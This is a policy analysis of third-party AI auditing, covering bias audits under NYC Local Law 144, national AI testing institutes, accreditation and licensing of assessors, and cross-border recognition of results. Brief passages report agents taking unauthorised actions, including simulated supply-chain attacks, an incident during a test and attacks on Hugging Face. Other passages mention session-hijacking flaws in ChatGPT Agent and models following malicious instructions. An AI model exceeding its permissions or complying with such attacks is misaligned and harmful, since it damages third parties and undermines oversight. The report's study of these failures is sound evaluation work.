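The closest precedent in AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers software that plays a large part in hiring or promotion decisions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use such software must have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about its use.

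The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law requires disclosure rather than certification. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

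*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked at the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

How many employers broke the law is unknown, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. An employer need not post anything if it uses no such software, or if it gives a human manager enough say in the decision. An applicant who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with an embarrassing audit also has a reason not to publish it, since the fine for a first violation is at most $500, while a published disparity could help someone sue for discrimination.

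The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025 and found the enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to a summary from the comptroller's office, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

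The department has promised improvements. DLA Piper, a law firm, said in January 2026 that employers might face stricter enforcement, and RiskTemplate wrote in April that the comptroller's 13 recommendations were pushing the city to look for violations itself. Promises and forecasts are weak evidence that practice has changed. Repeating the count by Wright and colleagues would be an easy way to find out whether more employers now post audits.

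### Conditions for success

PIP and the 737 MAX are famous because they went badly wrong, and products that work safely rarely prompt an inquiry. These cases therefore show how outside assessment can fail, but they are little use for estimating how often it does.

| Case | Who chose the assessor | Checks on the assessor's work | Who acted on bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | Almost none | The regulator, which distrusted the audits |
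| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | Surprise re-checks of 20% of readings | The regulator, mostly against the worst plants |
| California inspections | The state | Not part of the study | The state, with penalties |
| TRUSTe | The website | Very few | TRUSTe, which almost never revoked a seal |
| PIP | The manufacturer | Too weak to find the fraud | The French regulator, after ruptures |
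| 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | The FAA, with outdated information | The FAA, after two crashes |
| Local Law 144 | The employer | Almost none | Hardly anyone |

In both places where researchers measured a benefit, the company could not pick its assessor, and an authority with the power to punish it received the results. But frontier AI developers mostly still choose which outside assessors to let in, as OpenAI did when it invited four organisations to work inside the company.

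Frontier AI also has nobody whose regular job is to check the assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund separate studies of how good the audits are. Without such checks, a lenient assessor risks little except its reputation, and TRUSTe kept finding customers for years while the quality of its seal declined.

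Gujarat's re-checks worked because the law set numerical limits on pollution and a second laboratory could repeat the measurements. Frontier AI still lacks agreed pass marks for dangerous capabilities, so two assessors could reach opposite conclusions from the same results without either being clearly wrong.

Surprise checks are easier for public AI models than they were at PIP's factory, because anyone can open an account and test a model without telling the developer. But assessors still need the developer's permission to examine anything that is not public.

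The penalties for a bad result are also weak where assessment is voluntary. Gujarat's experience suggests that a developer slightly below an acceptable standard would have little reason to improve unless a regulator or a large customer was likely to act on the result.

The failure at PIP came to light because patients were injured, and the one at Boeing because two planes crashed. Gujarat's re-checks caught bad auditors without relying on reports of illness. In frontier AI, re-checks could start with automated tests, which a second assessor can rerun fairly cheaply if the developer grants it the same access as the first.

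## Public testing institutes and national programmes

Outside assessment needs trained people, reliable methods and willing customers, and frontier AI is short of all three. Governments can partly fill this gap by setting up public institutes that test models. They can also help private assessors with training, tools and money. Japan has put most of its effort into guidance and the United States into tests for national security, while Britain runs a large testing institute and is trying to build a private market for assessment.

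### Japan's AI Safety Institute

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, two months after the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima AI Process framework for advanced AI. Its secretariat works inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy for the institute. In its July 2026 slides, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) counts 12 ministries and agencies and five technical bodies as participants.

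This is a lot of supervision for a small staff. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) counts about 30 staff in January 2025, some of them part-time. It reports that AI specialists are scarce and that limits on civil servants' pay and conditions make them harder to hire. It also reports that the participating agencies have different rules for handling information, which slows the institute down.

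The institute has responded in part by borrowing people from companies. Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo. Such appointments bring in experience that the civil service lacks, but they create ties to industry that a full-time official would not have.

The institute mainly produces guides. In September 2024 it published one on what to evaluate in an AI system and another on how to red-team one. The evaluation guide covers ten topics, including harmful output, misinformation, privacy, robustness and data quality. Both guides are for organisations that develop or provide AI, so a company can use them to test its own product without an outsider. The institute has since added guides on data quality, AI incidents and the job of a chief AI officer. It also matched the concepts in Japan's AI guidelines for business with those in NIST's risk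 management framework, so that a company following one can see how far it meets the other.

In August 2024 the institute signed a partnership agreement with five national bodies: its host agency, the research institute RIKEN, and the national institutes for informatics, communications technology and industrial science. They do joint research with the institute and advise it, which gives it access to scientists it could not easily hire.

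The institute also took an early interest in certification. The ISO and IEC committee on AI had decided to work with ISO's committee on conformity assessment to develop a framework for assessing AI products. One idea under discussion was "joint certification", which would combine a certificate for an organisation with one for its product. This would address the main weakness of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only how an organisation manages AI. By July 2026 the institute had subgroups on conformity assessment, healthcare, robotics and data quality, with members mainly from the private sector. The certification scheme that operates in Japan, under ISMS-AC, developed separately.

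The institute did little testing in its first year. Its status report lists only one hands-on test of models, a red-teaming challenge in Singapore in November 2024 that focused on different languages and cultures. Japanese universities and the National Institute of Informatics took part. Such testing is useful because a model that behaves well in English may not do so in Japanese. Over the same period the institute gave 60 talks in Japan, and its activities looked more like those of a standards and education body than a test laboratory.

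The Japanese government's 2024 innovation strategy made the AI Safety Institute the country's central body for AI safety. Japan's AI act of 2025 did not make the institute a regulator. The act promotes the development and use of AI, carries no fines and does not require outside tests. The government can investigate problems and advise companies, and the institute can supply the technical knowledge. Companies need not follow the institute's guides or report whether they do, so it is difficult to tell how much effect the guides have had.

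### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes its testing team as the biggest in any government-backed AI body. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of results, AISI reports weaknesses in every system it tested. It also compares two models released six months apart. For some kinds of malicious request, experts had to work 40 times as hard to break one model's safeguards as the other's. Because the comparison involves only two models, it shows that much stronger safeguards are possible but not that all developers have them.

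For a long time AISI published little that a buyer could use. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, it had released only two detailed evaluations, although it had tested 22 models without naming them. A hospital choosing a chatbot learns nothing from a bad result for an unnamed model. Anonymity presumably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it removes the pressure of a published result.

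The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since published more results for named models. In September 2026, it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Another AISI study compared the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with that of closed models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap, which no single developer has much reason to measure, to estimate how long they have to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes available without safeguards.

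The British government credits AISI with helping companies find and fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. The institute has also influenced policy. In a letter published in November 2026, it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that AISI sees no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Burnham wanted an international agreement under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. He also offered AISI's help to companies and other countries. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

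Public testers can cause accidents too. In 2026 AISI published an incident report about an agent that took unauthorised actions during a routine cybersecurity test. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI deserves credit for publishing both, but an institute that handles dangerous models also needs outside checks on its precautions.

AISI still depends on developers to give it access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked how confident ministers were that developers tested their models thoroughly before release. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI's position as delicate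 as calls for regulation grow. Companies may be less open with a tester that could later help to punish them, but a tester with no powers can do little if a company refuses access.

### The British roadmap for private assessors

In September 2025 the British government published a plan for private firms to assess everyday AI products as well as the most advanced models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, the government's broad term for checking whether AI can be trusted. These companies contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Firms that assess other companies' AI were a relatively small part of this market.

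The roadmap's forecast of £18.8 billion by 2035 assumes that the barriers to adopting AI fall, and would require the market to grow about 30% a year for eleven years. An earlier UK government study suggested that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by then, which would require growth of about 18% a year. These official forecasts are so far apart that both are best treated as ambitions.

The DSIT roadmap found that there was no agreement on what makes a good assessment, that qualified staff were scarce, and that assessors could not get the information they needed and struggled to keep their methods up to date with AI. Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* notes that UKAS had not accredited the existing certifications. BSI's accreditation has since begun to close that gap for management systems.

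The earlier study had found a fifth problem: many potential customers did not understand the risks of AI or what assurance could do for them. Better-trained assessors will not help much if few companies want to hire them. The trade association techUK reports growing demand from investors, insurers and purchasing departments, but some of its members sell assurance.

As ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* explains, the government considered three ways to raise quality. It could certify or register individual assessors, certify the methods they use, or accredit their firms. Work has begun with individuals. By autumn 2026, the four immediate actions in the roadmap had produced the following:

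| Promise in September 2025 | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| A consortium to turn assurance into a profession | Launched in June 2026; still working on a voluntary code of ethics |
| A framework of skills | In progress |
| Best practice on the information developers should give assessors | In progress |
| An £11 million innovation fund | About to open for applications in September |

BCS, the professional body formerly known as the British Computer Society, chairs the consortium. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that the consortium has a year to finish the first three tasks, which are meant to prepare for professional certification, probably starting with auditors. techUK's *One year on* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed skills framework, clear career paths and a professional body among the market's problems. The government had set up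 the organisations it promised, but after a year they had not yet changed who could call themselves an AI auditor.

The most concrete result is the Centre for AI Measurement, which officially launched in November 2026. The government gave the contract to the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, puts the value at £10.5 million before tax for the four years to March 2030. The government awarded the contract without competition because it judged that no other supplier was technically suitable.

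According to the National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the centre will work on defining what a test measures, calculating its uncertainty and making results repeatable. This is a sensible use of public money because better methods benefit every assessor, so no single firm has enough reason to pay for them.

It is less clear how much money will reach other organisations. National Physical Laboratory's *NPL to establish new Centre for AI Measurement* calls the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund, and the centre's contract is worth almost as much as the whole £11 million fund. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists pilot projects, prototypes and new methods among the things the fund should support. If the contract is paid from the fund, firms will get very little unless the centre passes some of the money on. Even the full £11 million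 is far less than the extra £120 million for AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

### The United States

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and competition with foreign companies.

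The center's tests have led to security fixes. In 2025 it found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf. By combining them, an attacker could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The center has also published comparisons of Chinese and American models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The finding may well be correct, but the commerce secretary used its publication to promote American AI, and a government that wants its own companies to win is not neutral about which results to publicise.

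In June 2026, President Trump extended government testing with an executive order, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Biden had required developers of powerful systems to test them and share the results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office and has now created a voluntary process. PPC Land (2026) describes how it should work:

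1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
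4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the tests and the framework. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. The administration had already announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the White House cut this to 30 after objections from the industry. Thirty days may be enough for automated hacking tests, but it would be too short to repeat the eight-week trial with biology novices by Hong and colleagues, which would have fitted within 90 days. The limit is therefore more acceptable for the cyber risks the order covers than it would be for biological ones.

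Covered models will also be difficult to define well. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by PPC Land, warns that a model that looks harmless alone may be dangerous as part of a larger automated system. A definition broad enough to include such models would cover more models than the few people able to test them could handle.

Critics disagree about whether the process is too weak or too powerful. Craig McDonogh, a consultant also quoted by PPC Land, expects careful companies to take part and careless ones to decline without penalty. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute likes the voluntary approach but worries about the NSA director's discretion. He told O'Brien (2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*) that the government could "weaponize" the process against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic. His fear is reasonable,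 because earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift two restrictions on military use of its models. A federal judge blocked the label as unlawful retaliation.

The US government can also affect testing in other countries. Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed US government permission to give the Commission access to its Mythos model, according to people familiar with the talks. The Commission gained access in June. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that AISI began testing the latest models "following work with" developers and the US government. Institutes outside the United States may therefore need permission from both the developer and the US government to test the most powerful models.

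### Singapore, South Korea and China

Singapore began with a testing toolkit, AI Verify, which its digital agency, IMDA, launched in 2022. It combines a checklist of a company's practices with software that tests AI models for fairness, robustness and how well people can explain their outputs. IMDA later made the software open source and added a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models. AI Verify does not set a pass mark or guarantee that a system is safe. Companies can use it to check themselves, and outside assessors can use it to check the companies' results.

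In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested applications in real use, such as tools for hospitals and banks, instead of the underlying models. They first had to work out which failures would matter in each case, and suitable test data seldom existed. They often had to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. AI models were useful for grading the results, but humans had to check the grades. The lessons went into a starter kit for testing such applications. The pilot gave testers real customers, which the British roadmap has yet to do, but companies that volunteer for a government scheme are probably more cooperative than average.

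South Korea has tried to create demand for certification through its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The act lets the government support voluntary testing and certification with guidelines, equipment and training. Operators of "high-impact" AI should try to obtain certification in advance, and public bodies that want to use such AI should give priority to certified products. This preference may matter more than the training, because it offers developers something in return for the certification fee. TTA, a Korean standards association, already certifies the trustworthiness of AI products.

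China adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard in 2024, which gives companies a domestic basis for voluntary certification. CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, also evaluates AI products at companies' request. Because the government also has compulsory checks, buyers can infer less about a company's willingness to accept scrutiny from these services than they could from a purely voluntary scheme.

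### Public and private testers compared

A public institute does not need fees from the companies it tests, which removes one strong reason to be lenient. It can also use classified information. An intelligence agency may know which targets hostile states are attacking, or which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and can build tests around them. Classified questions are also unlikely to leak into a model's training data. But outsiders cannot check whether a classified test is any good, so they have to trust the government's conclusion.

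Neither public institutes nor private assessors have a clear advantage in expertise. AISI's team is far larger than that of a private specialist such as Apollo Research, but Japan's institute has struggled to hire. Both recruit from the same small group of people, so a generous budget for a public institute may take staff away from private assessors. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's extra £120 million would buy 260 to 520 audits at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-1, many more than the people now in the field could carry out in a year.

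Public institutes are best suited to testing a small number of very capable models. No government is likely to pay officials to test every bank chatbot or every program that screens job applicants. Private firms can do that work, and Singapore's pilot suggests that such testing depends heavily on knowing the particular business.

The greatest weakness of public testing is political, because ministers decide what an institute studies and how much money it gets. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute (AISI) the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its priorities. Governments also want investment from the companies they test. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, but the sum is larger than the institute's own funding increase, and accepting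 the credits may make a harsh report about either company more awkward for the government to publish.

Individuals can have similar conflicts. In her letter, Onwurah called it a "clear conflict of interest" for Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior job at Anthropic. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend for private auditors would be just as useful for officials.

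A public institute could also re-check private assessors' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and publish how often the results agreed. The institute would have no fees to lose, and comparing its findings with the private firms' would show if it had softened them under political pressure. But the institute and the firms would need the same access to the model, and in Britain, Japan and the United States the developer can still refuse it.

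## Approving assessors and recognising certificates abroad

Public institutes will never evaluate most AI systems, so the people who buy or regulate them will depend on private assessors. A buyer who cannot tell a safe AI system from an unsafe one will probably also struggle to tell a careful assessor from a careless one, so the lemons problem can recur among assessors. Somebody therefore has to decide which assessors are fit for the work. When a developer sells abroad, each country must also decide whether to accept an assessment done in another country.

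There are five main designs for approving assessors:

| Design | Entry test | Supervision | Penalty for bad work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation by a national body | Staff, procedures and impartiality meet an international standard | Repeat assessments, at least every two years | Suspension or loss of accreditation |
| Public register (California) | Information and an annual fee | Public complaints and state investigations | Removal, which ends the right to sell the audits it covers |
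| State licence (a federal bill) | Officials approve the assessor's independence and methods | Reports to the government at least every six months | Loss of the licence |
| Professional certification | Usually an exam, sometimes experience | Little so far in AI | In older professions, loss of the title |
| Overseer of auditors (the US accounting board) | Registration | Inspections of finished audits | Fines, bans or loss of registration |

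### Accreditation

After approving a certifier, an accreditation body keeps checking it, and sends staff to watch its auditors at work. A certifier can usually operate without accreditation, so losing it harms its business only if customers insist on accredited certificates.

The process is also slow. UKAS set up a project to develop accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that UKAS had accredited the first, BSI, by November 2025. ISO and IEC had published the standard nearly two years earlier. ICAEW says that assurance standards may be too static for such a fast-changing field.

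Newer schemes accredit the firms that test AI systems. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* describes one from CREST, a cybersecurity non-profit, for firms that test the security of generative AI. Ordinary security testers may never have dealt with prompt injection, and buyers had no independent way to check whether a firm understood it.

Singapore has a public scheme with a wider scope. In May 2026 the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the digital agency IMDA, announced an accreditation programme for AI testers. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) gave its expected start as the third quarter. The programme opened slightly late, on 14 October. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

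The foundation checks whether a firm can carry out the tests it offers, using guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. It also examines the firm's finances, track record and capacity. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which the firm must apply again under any updated rules. The short term suits a field whose test methods date quickly. Accreditation covers specific competencies, so a firm approved to test chatbots for leaks of personal data may not be approved to test agents.

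The foundation also introduces accredited firms to possible customers. That gives good firms a reason to apply, but a body trying to build up a young industry may hesitate to expel one of its first five members. Random re-checks like Gujarat's would guard against this.

### California's register and designation

On 9 September 2026, California adopted AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a higher status for auditors with proven expertise. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom as saying that "recent incidents" had reinforced the need for safeguards.

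The register must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack might therefore fall outside the definition if no state law depended on the result.

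According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must pay an annual fee, print their registration number on their advertising, and give the state's Government Operations Agency specified information, most of which it will publish. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Registration will make auditors easier to find and punish, but it is weak evidence that they do good work.

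The final law is also less strict about conflicts of interest than an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The version Newsom signed bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit. It also forbids an audit by anyone with an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints about them.

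SB 813 is meant to identify the better auditors. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating an auditor as an independent verification organisation. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff and are free from control by the companies they assess. They may not take fees that depend on the result, but they may charge those companies market rates, so they are still under pressure to win the next contract.

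The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It has to consider misleading applications or reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding.

An earlier version of the law, as described by the California Assembly, would have created a state AI standards commission, with a minimum standard for compliance with the law and an advanced one for systems that substantially exceeded it. The final law leaves the work to an existing agency and to working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are practical, but they also share an interest in tests that are not too hard.

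SB 813 does not require any developer to hire a designated organisation. Courts may treat an audit done to the standard as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, but for most developers the designation will matter only if customers or other laws start to require it.

### Licences and pilots

A licence is stronger than California's designation because nobody may do the work without one. The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House of Representatives bill dated July 2026, would create a federal licence for organisations that assess the very largest AI developers. An under secretary of commerce would have to find that an applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

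The bill defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent officials could easily disagree about that balance, so the entry test would be hard to apply consistently. The supervision is better designed, because the assessor would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first.

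The penalty is unusually severe, because the under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. The assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would make lenient reports much riskier for assessors. It could also encourage them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, which might obscure the serious ones.

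Virginia considered a state licence before deciding to study the idea. A January 2026 bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *A BILL to amend the Code of Virginia* (2026), would have put the state's chief information officer in charge of licensing. The General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) instead required a legislative commission to examine whether risk can be measured, what other states do and how much a scheme would cost, and to report by 1 November. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition predicts a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on some of them, so its forecast may be optimistic.

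Connecticut will run a small pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five organisations to check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to an analysis by the legislature's research office, OLR (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) established the pilot, which starts on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an audit firm.

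A policy institute, IMRP, must evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. More AI laws could usefully include such a requirement. The evaluation will be difficult because volunteers are unlikely to be typical and five assessors may have few clients.

### Certifying individuals

The designs so far provide for approving organisations, but the quality of an audit depends heavily on the people who do it. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them.

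Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, since checking AI in finance requires different skills from checking social media. They also warn that certification is no "silver bullet". A well-qualified auditor can still work for a firm that depends on one client, or have too little access to find problems.

Some certificates for individuals already exist. ISTQB, the software testers' body, offers an exam in testing AI-based systems to people who have passed its foundation exam. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI)* recommends the exam to testers, as well as to project managers and others who want a general understanding. A pass is therefore reasonable evidence that someone knows the basics but little evidence that they could lead an audit of a frontier developer.

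Doctors and lawyers who have passed their exams can still be struck off. In most places, AI auditing has no protected title, so an auditor expelled by one professional body could usually keep working.

### An overseer of auditors

The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 after the fraud at the energy company Enron. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a public company. Inspectors then choose some of the firm's finished audits and review the working papers. They inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. The board can fine firms, ban individuals and cancel registrations. It gets most of its money from compulsory fees on public companies, so no company can punish it for a harsh finding by withholding payment.

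Brundage and colleagues propose a similar overseer for AI auditors. Frontier AI has so few developers that inspectors could review every audit each year instead of a sample. They could also rerun some tests, whereas accounting inspectors mostly read documents.

Even a strong overseer can miss problems or let confidential information leak. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that senior staff had used leaked information about which audits the board planned to inspect. They had reviewed the working papers for those audits before the inspectors came. An overseer of AI would likewise need to keep its choice of tests secret.

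Of the five designs, the overseer is the best at catching bad work because only it routinely inspects finished audits. But it is expensive, and hard to justify until there are enough audits to inspect. Accreditation and registers cost less to start with, and an overseer could take them over later.

### How one country accepts another's result

A developer that sells in ten countries could face ten separate assessments. At the price Brundage and colleagues estimate for an AAL-1 audit, these would cost $3 million to $6 million in total and occupy ten teams from a very small pool of experts. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards for AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

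Mutual recognition can remove much of this duplication. Under such an arrangement, each country treats certain results from the others as if its own assessors had produced them. It usually takes four steps:

1. **Shared standards.** Assessors in both countries check the same requirements in a similar way. Japan's accreditation criteria for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, for instance, use the international text unchanged.
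2. **Peer review.** Experts from foreign accreditation bodies visit a country's accreditation body, read its files and watch it assess a certifier. They return every few years.
3. **An agreement between accreditation bodies.** Those that pass the review promise to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own.
4. **An agreement between governments.** Regulators need not follow a promise made by accreditation bodies, so a legally required check usually needs a treaty or a clause in the importing country's law.

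Agreements with many members save a great deal of negotiation. Ten countries would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair, but each country has to join a common agreement only once.

Most of the progress in AI has been on the first step, though mainly for management systems, and testing is further behind. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarks and red-teaming of generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. Without such a standard, if a Japanese laboratory reported a 2% failure rate and a Singaporean one reported 4%, the difference might be due to different questions or stricter marking.

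Customers also have to accept the formal recognition. BSI maintains three accreditations for the same service, probably because some buyers still want to see a familiar name.

A government can also accept foreign audits without any agreement. SB 813 directs California's agency to let assessors, as far as practicable, reuse audits prepared for "substantially similar requirements" elsewhere if those audits meet California's own requirements. That could save a developer from paying for the same audit twice, although the agency will have to decide what counts as similar.

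### A system certified in Tokyo

Suppose a company in Tokyo sells software that ranks job applicants. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier accredited by ISMS-AC, and an independent laboratory has tested the software for security and bias. The company now wants customers in Singapore and the European Union.

| Finding from Tokyo | In Singapore | In the European Union |
|---|---|---|
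| The company manages AI risks to ISO/IEC 42001 | Carries over if the accreditation bodies' agreement covers it | The same, but it does not establish compliance with the AI Act |
| The software resisted a set of attacks | Carries over if the version and safeguards are the same | Carries over on the same condition |
| The software treated groups of Japanese applicants alike | Repeat with local applicants | Repeat with local applicants and languages |
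| The company complies with Japanese law | Repeat against Singaporean law | Repeat against EU and national law |

The certificate is the easiest to use abroad because it covers the company's own processes, which stay the same when the customer is in another country. If a Singapore office adapts the software, however, that work may fall outside the certificate's scope.

The results of the bias test are less useful abroad. Software that treats men and women alike when it reads Japanese applications may not do so with English ones, and the Tokyo laboratory will have had no reason to compare how it treats Singapore's Chinese, Malay and Indian applicants. Singapore therefore needs new tests, but these can reuse the laboratory's method, and developing the method is often a large part of the work.

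A Singaporean customer might also ask for a report from a locally accredited tester. The AI Verify Foundation expects accredited firms to commit to doing business in Singapore, so a laboratory that operates only in Tokyo could not easily qualify.

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk and sets requirements that the company must meet even if it holds a Japanese certificate. For products that need a European notified body, a Japanese assessor could do the work only under an agreement between Japan and the EU. Their mutual recognition agreement, in force since 2002, covers goods such as radio equipment, electrical products and medicines, but not AI. It lets Japanese assessors check radio equipment against European rules, but a pass under Japanese rules does not count as a pass in Europe. An agreement on AI would probably work the same way.

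### Comparing guidance and testing together

Governments can prepare for recognition by finding out where their rules agree. Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST did this for their guidance, comparing the terms in April 2024 and the underlying concepts in September. An auditor can use the comparison to write one set of questions for both. But both sets of guidance are voluntary, and no company was checked as part of this work, so neither country had a result to recognise.

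Public institutes have gone further by testing the same models together. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Shortly before, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had piloted a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. In early 2025 members tested two models in ten languages, including Japanese, Malay and Kiswahili, and found that AI graders were useful but still needed human checks. A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents. The network has since changed its name to emphasise measurement and evaluation.

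These exercises mainly check the tests themselves. If two institutes run the same questions on the same model and get different scores, they can look for the cause in the translation, the settings or the marking. Models that anyone can download are convenient for this because each institute can run its own copy without asking the developer. Closed models are harder to share, though the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in 2024.

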